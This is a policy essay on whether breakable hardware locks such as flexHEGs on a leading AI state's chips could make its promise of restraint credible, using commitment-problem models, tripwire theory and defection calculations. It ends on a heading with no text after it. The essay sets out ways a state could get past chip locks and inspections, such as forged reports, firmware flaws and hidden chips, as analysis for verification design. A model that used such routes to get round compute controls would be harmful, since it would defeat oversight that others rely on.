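# Hardware locks as tripwires against defection by a leading AI state

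## Why rivals doubt a leading AI state's promises, and what a lock on its chips could change

Hardware locks on AI chips are a proposed way for a state with a large lead in AI to back a promise of restraint. The locks would sit in or around the chips that train and run AI systems and block certain uses unless other parties approved them. The hard case is when the state making the promise also owns the chips.

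Suppose one state, the leading state, is well ahead of its rivals in AI and promises not to use AI to overpower them. To back the promise, it locks its own chips and gives its rivals some of the keys, so that the chips will not do forbidden work until the key holders agree. But the chips are in the leading state's own guarded data centres, where its engineers can work on them for as long as they like and could probably get past the locks eventually. This raises the question of whether the locks make the promise any more credible.

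One answer is that the locks only have to let other states see a betrayal coming in time to respond, even if they can't stop the leading state. To judge that answer, it helps to know why rivals would doubt the leading state's promise, which they may do even if they don't think it is lying.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when two sides both prefer a deal to a fight, but one will later have reason to break the deal and nobody can hold it to its word. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how this can lead to war even between states that have no secrets from each other and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. In his model, one state is about to become stronger, and both know that it will then demand more and the other will have to give way. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its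 odds are still good, which is called preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an attack, because what it fears is the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a compact condition for when this happens. Let war destroy a share *d* of whatever the two states are dividing, and let the rising state's chance of winning a war go up by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state does better by fighting at once whenever

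Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

Suppose two states split benefits worth 100 a year evenly, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, fighting is worth an average of 40 a year to each, so both prefer the even split. Now suppose AI will soon raise the leading state's chance of winning to 90 per cent. It could then expect 72 a year from fighting, so nobody will believe its promise to keep accepting 50. The most it can credibly leave its rival is 28 a year, less than the 40 the rival can expect from fighting today. Even if the leading state gave up the whole 100 in the first year, the rival would be worse off in total from the seventh year on than if it had fought. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits,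 the rival does better in the long run by fighting now if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points, and here it falls by 40.

Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise that a stronger Russia would not push too hard in the Balkans. But Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat pushier Russia, so Russia would have pushed. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

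States keep many promises that nobody can enforce, usually because they will have to deal with each other again. That reason weakens when one side could destroy the other. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim could not retaliate, so a policy of answering betrayal with betrayal would not protect him.

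Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to the United States and advanced AI. Rivals may fear that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage, a lead so large that they can no longer resist or retaliate effectively. Patell and Guest doubt that this is certain, but rivals may act on the fear anyway. A promise the United States makes today is weak for two reasons. Penalties that look heavy now may matter little to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Its intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

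A state cannot get around this by spending heavily to prove its good faith, because an aggressive state would do the same. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state has even more to gain from heading off a preventive war, since it is waiting for the chance to dominate.

Limiting what the leading state can do later could help. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. He sees a precedent in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed others matching gains. A lock on the leading state's chips would be a limit of this kind, if it held.

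Writers disagree about how serious the danger of preventive war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay that builds on Fearon, argues that the risk is significant. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and the two front-runners, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at runaway speed.

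The uncertainty also makes the leading state's task easier. As Patell and Guest observe, rivals may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one against them. In the example above, a rival that gave the jump to 90 per cent only one chance in three, and otherwise expected the even split to last, would expect about 43 a year from waiting, more than the 40 from fighting. So a lock may need to lower the rival's estimate of that chance only a little, and does not have to remove all doubt.

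### Chips, keys and signatures

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a leading system takes many thousands of them, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Because no one can train such a system without these chips, people who want to enforce rules on AI often focus on the hardware.

These locks rely on cryptographic signatures. A key holder has a secret key, in effect a very long number, which a computer can combine with a message to produce a signature that fits only that message. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the fit, but not to produce a signature. A locked chip would carry the key holders' public keys. Its operator would submit a request, say to run a certain kind of job for the next month, and the key holders would sign it or decline. The chip would check the signatures and run the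 job only if it had all the required ones. One proposed design of this kind is the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a tamper-protected unit on the chip that checks or enforces agreed rules.

Forging a valid signature is infeasible in practice, so the weak point is the hardware. Whoever has the chip can try to open it and alter the circuit that acts on the result of the signature check, or replace the public keys with their own. Either change would be a bypass, meaning a way to make a locked chip work without the key holders' approval. The leading state could also steal the secret keys or build new chips without locks.

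States already put locks on their weapons. Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from firing without authorisation. But those locks restrain individual officers, while a lock on the leading state's AI chips has to restrain the state that owns them. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that when AI systems bargain, the clever owner of a physical commitment device may have arranged the surroundings to leave itself a way out, however sturdy the device looks. The same seems to hold for bargaining between states.

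### Preventing, delaying and revealing

To prevent a breach, a lock would have to withstand any resources the leading state could use against it. Rivals would then have little need to monitor it. But their security would depend on a technically advanced state being unable to defeat a device in its own possession, even with unlimited time, and it is hard to see why they should be confident of that.

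A lock that delays is more like a safe. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with good tools. The burglar can still get in eventually, but the delay is useful if the police arrive first.

Other devices only reveal tampering. An electricity meter often has a wire seal that a householder could cut in a second with pliers, but the next inspector would see the cut. Engineers call a device tamper-evident if interference leaves signs, whether or not the device also resists it. The seal is useful only if an inspector comes and the householder cares what the inspector finds.

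A real chip lock could both delay a bypass and reveal it. It might resist drilling for some weeks and also erase a stored secret at the first sign of intrusion, after which the chip could no longer prove to outsiders that it was intact. Without that signal, the leading state could take as long as it needed to break the lock in private. Rivals also need the delay, because otherwise they would learn of the breach only when it was already complete.

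### Three claims about a breach

The case for breakable locks therefore depends on three claims about what would happen if the leading state broke them. The breach would be visible, it would take a long time, and rivals could trace it to that state. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two were true.

If breaches are visible, the leading state can no longer commit a covert breach, one that it hides. It must either keep its promise or commit an open breach, which others can see and attribute to it. For this to work, rivals need early evidence that does not depend on the leading state's word. The locks must also cover nearly all the chips that matter. Patell and Guest similarly argue that verifying AI systems requires ruling out unknown systems as well as checking known ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. False alarms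 must also be rare, because rivals would learn to ignore frequent ones.

Slowness refers to breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the capability it had forgone once it drops its restraint. Rivals can use only part of that time. Their usable warning is the time left for a response to take effect after they have noticed the breach, attributed it and decided what to do. If they need three months to notice, two to attribute and four to decide, a twelve-month breakout leaves them three months, while an eight-month breakout ends before they have decided.

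In the earlier example, those months can determine whether the rival fights or gives in. Suppose the leading state breaks its locks and its chance of winning a war begins to climb from 50 towards 90 per cent. If the rival's response takes effect at 60 per cent, the rival can expect 32 a year from fighting and 28 from giving in, so it does better to fight. The leading state then gets 48, less than the 50 it had by keeping its promise. If the response takes effect only at 70 per cent, the rival can expect just 24 from fighting and does better to give in. A rival that can count on early warning also has less reason to start a war today, because it can still fight later on nearly the same terms.

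Even when the chips stand on its own soil, a leading state can deny responsibility for a breach by blaming a hardware fault, a rogue company or a foreign hacker, and its rivals may be glad to believe it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes a similar response when the Berlin Wall went up. The West's commitment to the city as a whole was vague enough to be read as not requiring force, and the West chose that reading. Evidence of a breach has to be good enough that governments which would rather not act cannot explain it away.

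### Schelling's tripwire

Schelling also discusses the term "tripwire" in connection with West Berlin. The Allied garrison of about 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote of the troops, and in a way that guaranteed the fighting could not end there. He thought the names "trip wire" and "plate glass window", which remained in use, oversimplified this role.

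A tripwire can serve as an alarm, which makes an intrusion unmistakable, or as a trigger, which makes a response more likely. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on deterrence, describes the American troops in Europe as both. They guarded against "salami tactics", a series of small encroachments none of which is clearly an invasion, and they made sure that the Americans would actually want to respond to an invasion.

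A lock on AI chips would alert rivals if the leading state broke its promise, but it would not commit them to respond. The American tripwire in Berlin was set against an opponent, and it committed the United States to react. A leading state that locks its own chips sets a tripwire against itself, which leaves its rivals free to do nothing. Something else would have to commit them, such as a response they had announced in advance or a penalty they could readily impose. For example, Patell and Guest sketch an arrangement in which the United States houses many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and uses them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

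Scholars disagree about how well tripwires work even when they are made of soldiers. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that small deployments do not deter aggression. Slack, in a University of Chicago dissertation, finds that they do deter open conventional war, but attributes much of the effect to the reinforcements that would follow. He adds that determined attackers turn to methods that do not trip the wire. Both points apply to chips. A lock that only raises an alarm will not restrain a leading state much if there is no force behind it, and the state might go around the locks, for instance by turning the results of permitted civilian research into weapons. Tripwires also work with varying probability, and Schelling complained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that people spoke of them as either working or not working.

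The main objection to the tripwire argument, which also has a formal version, is that a strong enough leading state can break its locks openly. It loses little by being seen, because its rivals can no longer punish it.

The objection seems right if the leading state can reach a decisive advantage with its locks still in place, because the alarm would then come too late to matter. If the state has to break the locks first, it must do so while its rivals can still hurt it, and the quantity to measure is how much warning they get.

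## The flexHEG proposal: AI chips whose rules only several states together can change

How much warning rivals get depends on how the lock works, and the flexHEG is one of the few locks that researchers have described in enough detail to judge this. David Dalrymple had the original idea, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between states.

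The flexHEG proposal mostly assumes an agreement in which all the major states put the same locks on their chips. A leading state that locked only its own chips and handed out keys could use the same hardware, though some of the risks would change.

### A second processor and a sealed box

A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so it can check, encrypt or block them. They suggest building it into the network card that connects AI chips to each other, because an outside firm could replace that card without redesigning the chip.

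From this position the guarantee processor can log how many calculations its chip has done, attach the log to any data it sends on, and merge in the logs that arrive with data from other chips. Each result then comes with a record of the computing used to produce it, and the processors can halt a training run that exceeds an agreed limit. An operator might try to evade the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne would impose a delay before the chip could use data from outside. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a three-month delay, they estimate that a run ten times over the limit would take at least thirty months.

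The guarantee processor has no access to what people do with the results. Aarne and Petrie point out that a search for security holes in a computer system looks the same whether whoever runs it wants to fix the holes or exploit them. So a flexHEG can limit the size of training runs much more easily than it can ban military uses. A leading state that promised not to overpower its rivals would have to restrict some measurable activity, such as very large training runs, as a stand-in for what the rivals fear.

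The secure enclosure is a sealed box around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A fine conducting mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties if someone cuts through it, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes the secret key it uses to sign reports. It can also disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. Otherwise a rival might look for a way to destroy the leading state's chips from abroad.

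The box must also allow for cooling and repairs in a data centre. A single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the walls or the walls must conduct the heat away. Chips also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. If technicians may open boxes for repairs, they could open them for other reasons and claim to be making repairs. A bigger box could hold spare chips and stay shut for longer, but anyone who broke into it would get many chips at once.

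### Changing the rules and renewing the licences

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. The processor installs new firmware only if a set number of the key holders have signed it (a *k*-of-*n* rule), so the owner cannot loosen the rules alone. An update can also change who the key holders are if enough of the current ones sign it.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each key holder is a major state or bloc, and all of them must sign any change to the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on this veto, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slowed one state's chips in particular.

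A veto is little use if owners can ignore updates, so each version of the rules expires, for example after three months. The device then locks down unless it has a new version. If the key holders cannot agree on one, a majority can extend the old version, so that no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But a state could abuse this by agreeing to stricter rules in public while it and a few partners secretly signed an extension of the old rules for some of their data centres.

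An operating licence is a signed, temporary permission to run. According to Petrie and colleagues, an expiring licence is the only reliable way to shut a chip down, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any order to stop. A chip that needs new licences to keep running will stop if the owner blocks them. Operators can load licences by any channel, so the chips need no internet connection.

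Suppose a leading state's largest training runs need licences signed by two rivals, and each licence lasts three months. If the rivals suspect a breach on 1 March and stop signing, the last licence runs out by the end of May. Any large run after that would mean someone had bypassed the locks. Shorter licences would stop large runs sooner, but they would also let rivals disrupt the leading state's AI industry at shorter notice, which any government would be reluctant to accept. The leading state might accept licences for large training runs only, with a permanent set of basic rules that always allowed ordinary use. But Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a flaw in those basic rules without the chip owner's cooperation.

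The design also lets an owner make a "binding commitment" by setting a rule on its own chips that it cannot revoke for a fixed period. The owner can prove to others that it has done this. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states promise to renew such commitments some time before they expire. If a leading state promised to renew a one-year commitment three months early and failed to do so, its rivals would have three months' notice before the rule expired. They would get no such notice if the state bypassed the locks instead of waiting for the commitment to expire.

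### Verifying or enforcing

States could use this hardware merely to check on each other. Under such a verifying agreement, the chips let owners run anything, but owners must show signed reports of what they have run. An owner can prove that it has not trained a forbidden model by showing that its permitted jobs and idle time add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Under an enforcing agreement, the chips block forbidden work.

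A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to deter a state that cheats in secret, because that state fears discovery. Enforcing the rules against a state that cheats openly requires a stronger enclosure, one that disables the chip before engineers can get past the lock.

When a state leaves a verifying agreement, the reports stop, so other states know at once which state has left. But the chips are already unlocked, so their owner can turn them to forbidden work the same day. Under an enforcing agreement, the owner must first defeat the locks.

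Aarne and Petrie nevertheless lean towards agreements that verify compliance over agreements that enforce it. If one state leaves a verifying agreement, the others can drop their own restraint immediately, so the first to leave gains little. If one state secretly bypasses an enforcing agreement, the others' chips stay locked while they work out how to remove the locks. Aarne and Petrie build their formal model of when a state would defect on this difference.

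That argument assumes that the states are roughly level. Rivals far behind a leading state gain little from being free to race it. They need time to do something else, such as cut off its supplies or threaten force, and an agreement that only verifies compliance gives them hardly any. If only the leading state's chips have locks, the rivals also can't be trapped by locks of their own. So enforcement looks better here than in the agreement Aarne and Petrie have in mind. They accept that verification alone would be dangerous if breaking the rules briefly could bring a decisive advantage. In 2025 they thought such an advantage implausible because, with nearly continuous checks, the violation might have to succeed within hours.

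### Each bloc builds the other's box

A leading state would probably be the best maker of AI chips, so its rivals would suspect it of building in a secret way around the locks. They would have some reason to, since observers have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. States could review an existing design together, or develop a new one together and make each side justify every choice. Software and circuit layouts suit this kind of review fairly well. Physical defences are harder to check, because nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure will withstand every tool.

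Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to make use of the suspicion between blocs. Bloc A would design and make the enclosures for bloc B's chips, and bloc B would do the same for bloc A's. Each bloc would then want the enclosures it makes to be as strong as possible. To tamper with their own chips, the leading state's engineers would have to open enclosures made by a rival whose security depended on keeping them out.

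This would not remove the technical gap between the two sides. A rival that is behind in AI may be behind in other technology too, and its best box may not withstand a better-equipped opponent for long. The leading state would also have to let its rival enclose some of its most valuable machines in a device that can destroy chips. Aarne and Petrie think that keeping the makers away from the chips afterwards would address many fears of hidden access.

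They would not extend the swap to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licence mechanism might let the maker restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Instead, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, built to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the two disagreed. Each processor would then block any backdoor in the other. They think the scheme would remain viable even if using two processors raised the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

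### The owner's ways out

A leading state that wanted to break its promise could physically alter its chips, exploit a flaw in their software, falsely report some of them missing, or refuse inspections and work on the locks unobserved. The table rates each route against the three claims that the case for breakable locks depends on.

| Way out | Visible or hidden? | Slow or fast? | Attributable or deniable? |
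|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chips physically | Hidden until an inspection or a missing report reveals it | Slow, because engineers must treat each device | Attributable, if a register links each chip to its owner |
| Using a software flaw | Hidden, because the enclosure stays intact | Fast, because the same attack works on every similar device | Deniable as a bug or the work of a hacker |
| Letting chips "go missing" | The loss may be visible, but the later use is hidden | Slow, if the chips disappear a few at a time | Deniable as theft or accident |
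| Refusing inspection | Visible at once | The refusal is immediate, but the locks still hold | Attributable, though the state can offer excuses |

The tripwire argument works best against physical alteration of the devices. Petrie and Aarne think that a capable state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and note that someone has publicly broken an older commercial security device. They cannot estimate how much each further device would cost to alter, and that cost matters more than whether a first attempt succeeds. A state may need to open only one device to steal a model held inside the system, but it might have to alter thousands or millions to escape its licences on a useful scale. Petrie and Aarne imagine a covert effort with hundreds of specialists and an open one with thousands. The time these specialists would need to unlock a whole fleet is the most warning that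 rivals could get.

A software flaw could defeat all three claims at once. Attackers can exploit it without opening the enclosure, so an inspector who examines the device finds nothing wrong. A working attack can be repeated on every device with the same firmware. If rivals find out, the state can say it didn't know about the flaw. The attack might also let the owner forge the device's signed reports, so rivals would keep receiving apparent proof of good behaviour from chips doing forbidden work.

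Aarne and Petrie consider this the more worrying way for an enforcing agreement to fail. They add that a state which had found such a flaw could refuse to sign new firmware, keeping everyone else bound by the old rules. Even if only the leading state's chips had locks, that state could use a veto over new firmware to block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting. The design allows different signature thresholds, so the key holders could reduce this danger by requiring fewer signatures for security repairs than for rule changes. That would help only if someone else found the flaw, and the leading state would presumably have the best AI systems for finding flaws. Its rivals would have to rely on open designs, mathematical proofs of correctness and weaker AI.

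Instruments outside the chip offer another check because they do not depend on its software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists separate measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. A state that had forged its chips' reports would still have to disguise forbidden work as permitted work in these measurements.

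In the third route in the table, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, a government reports that some chips were lost in transit or stolen, and secretly moves them to a hidden data centre. The excuse is plausible only if chips sometimes do go missing. If a leading state had two million locked chips and reported one in two hundred missing, it could hide 10,000. Under a verifying agreement, those chips would keep working. Under an enforcing agreement with licences, the key holders could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, and the chips would stop working unless whoever held them found a bypass. Refusing would also test the government's story, since a government that had really lost the chips should not mind if they stopped working.

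Refusing inspection is the most open of the four, but even a refusal can be ambiguous. A government might cite military secrecy to keep inspectors out of one building while admitting them everywhere else. Rivals would then have to decide whether this was a breach or an ordinary dispute, and the time they spent deciding would leave them less time to respond.

The leading state could also build new chips without locks, but that would probably be slow and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced stage of chip production, and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors.

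### Catching altered chips by sampling

Inspectors cannot take every device apart, but they do not need to. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers examine about one in every thousand finished devices before they leave the factory. If testers sample a share *p* of the devices, each altered chip escapes with a chance of 1 − *p*, and *n* altered chips all escape with a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

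1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 10 per cent if 100 chips have been altered, 63 per cent if 1,000 have, and 95 per cent if 3,000 have.

The same formula applies to chips in data centres if inspectors choose them at random. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. If a state altered that many, a single round of sampling at 1 in 1,000 would have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it altered 16,000, the number Meta used for Llama 3, it would escape detection about once in nine million tries. Sampling is therefore a good defence only against large covert bypasses.

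Inspections also take time, and the leading state could be using altered chips throughout. If inspectors drew a new sample every month, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips in the first month, 86 per cent by the second and 95 per cent by the third.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips in a single round would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. A single suspicious chip may not convince anyone, because the owner can blame a careless repair. Inspectors could then take a second, larger sample. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 were altered, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten altered ones, which would be harder to explain as careless repairs.

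Random sampling needs a complete list to draw from. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a registry of AI chips, including those without locks, and of the data centres that hold them and the factories that make them. The registry would also help with attribution, because an altered chip would have a known owner. Inspectors could visit at random to check that the chips were still at their registered locations.

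Other records would make it harder to tamper with chips between inspectors' visits. Each device could log when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. Cameras installed by a trusted party could watch the racks, as long as the footage revealed nothing about the computations. Devices could also send regular signals that all was well, and a missed signal would prompt an investigation. The time a chip takes to answer a message from a known place can also show roughly where it is, though usually only to the level of a country. That would reveal if a chip had been smuggled abroad, but not if it had been moved to a secret site in the same country.

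### How ready the parts were in 2026

Some parts of a flexHEG are closer to ready than others. Firms already sell security devices that wipe their secrets when someone breaks in, and some AI chips can encrypt their work and sign reports about it. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the top rating under the main American standard for such devices, but none was an AI chip. They estimated in 2025 that engineers could fit tamper-evident enclosures to existing AI chips within one to three years. For flexHEGs built into new chips, they estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work for those chips to replace the others in leading AI development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. On these estimates, states could use hardware to verify promises years before they could use it to enforce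 them.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include checks built into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into holding monitored chips to the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable, even though some of the methods are unfinished. They are confident that monitored chips can be held to the rules because, as a last resort, the operator can cut the power to the whole site. But if the operator is the state breaking the rules, nobody else can cut the power. They also don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

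Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the first problem to defeat an agreement. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a specific company. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners, but the pair think roughly a million may be unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 such chips can look like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If a state is actively hiding a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected.

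Rivals would therefore want an early count of the chips the leading state owned before the locks existed, because no licence can switch off a chip left out of that first count.

### American proposals cover exported chips

The United States may soon require a much simpler mechanism on some AI chips, but only on chips that go abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require a mechanism that can show whether chips have been illegally diverted, and it covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

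Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists options for the mechanism other than a lock, including inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that staff of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer and a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections when it should ask for random ones. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so the sampling arithmetic no longer holds.

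By early December 2026 the Act was still not law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Political Wire relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which members of his committee wanted in the final defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

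If the Act passes, it will help the United States locate other countries' chips, but it will not give any other country a key to chips in an American data centre or a way to check what those chips are doing.

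## The flexHEG authors' calculation of when a state would break the agreement

A state that has found a way around the locks may still prefer not to use it. In an appendix to their study of agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie calculate when a state would make that choice. In their model, two major powers have fitted flexHEGs to their AI chips and agreed to limit how they use the chips. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side finds out about a breach, it abandons the limits too, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

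### The value of breaking first

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race, which means gaining technological dominance without a catastrophe, is worth U(W). Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, for example because the states lose control of their AI systems or go to war. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, if there is no catastrophe. The agreement holds as long as

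U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The left side is what a state can expect from breaking first, and the right side is what it gets by staying in.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if a state's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEGs could expose a violation so quickly that a state would be very unlikely to have so good a chance. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and if it is worth 4, a state should break the agreement even with a 30 per cent chance of winning.

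The result depends heavily on U(W), the value a state places on winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it near 1. They chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance, though a government with larger ambitions could set it higher.

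Surveys offer at least some evidence on the risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimates of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster ranged from 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Aarne and Petrie raise the 5 per cent figure to 10, because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future and because the researchers probably left out wars over AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was rapid, and 2 per cent if it was slow. At 2 per cent, the threshold in the main example would be 68 per cent instead of 74. The agreement depends, though, on how high governments believe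 the risk is.

The inequality applies to a state that expects the other to comply. Suppose whoever breaks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The first state can then expect 0.81 and the second 0.54, so both would rather keep the agreement. But a state that expects the other to break it does better by breaking it too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Evidence of compliance is therefore useful even when nobody is cheating, because it reduces each state's fear that the other will break the agreement first.

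### The risk at which breaking never pays

If the race is dangerous enough, even a state that is sure to beat its rival should not start it. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives the risk at which this happens:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The risk has to exceed a third for a prize worth 1.5, a half for a prize worth 2, and three quarters for a prize worth 4.

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which appears to be a slip. The two formulas give the same result only when U(W) is 2. Under the printed formula, the risk needed to deter a state would fall as the prize became more valuable, and a 25 per cent risk would be enough for a prize worth 4. But by their own inequality, a state sure of beating its rival could expect 3 from breaking the agreement at that risk, three times what it gets by keeping it. The slip does not affect the 74 per cent figure, which follows from the main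 inequality.

Aarne and Petrie also admit that this result is unrealistic, because a state with a commanding lead could slow down and take more care. Suppose a race carries a 35 per cent risk and the leading state has a 95 per cent chance of winning it. With a prize worth 1.5, breaking the agreement is worth 0.93, so the state keeps it. If going more slowly cut the risk to 20 per cent and the state's chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08, and the state would break it. Aarne and Petrie consider this a minor problem for the cases that interest them most. It is a bigger problem for a leading state, which by definition has some lead it could use to slow down.

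Their assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe is also doubtful, because most governments would presumably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state has less to fear from a race, and the threshold in the main example drops from 74 to 68 per cent. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility. But catastrophe could also be worth less than 0, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which uses a similar model. If losing stays at 0 and catastrophe counts as −1, the threshold rises to 81 per cent.

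### A leading state with an 80 per cent chance

Aarne and Petrie assume that the two states start level. They treat a leading state's decision to join an agreement as the same choice, but with a higher chance of winning the race. They say that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, given plausible values for the prize and the risk.

With a prize worth 1.5, such a state would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent:

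1.5 × (1 − P(doom)) × 0.8 < 1, so P(doom) > 1/6

That is more than the 10 per cent in the main example, where racing would be worth 1.08 to this state. Even at the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, racing would be worth 1.02. At 10 per cent, the state would join only if it valued winning at less than about 1.39. So the claim is correct only if the leading state believes the risk is higher, or values winning less, than the states in the main example do.

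The rival could try to close the gap with concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. In the main example, it would need to make the agreement worth just over 1.08 to the leading state. The rival could concede a lot and still do better than the 0.27 it can expect from a race. But if the leading state's chance of winning later grew to 90 per cent, racing would be worth about 1.22 to that state, and it would want larger concessions. This is Fearon's problem of the rising state again, and the locks address it only if they also stop the lead from growing.

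### What exposure can take away

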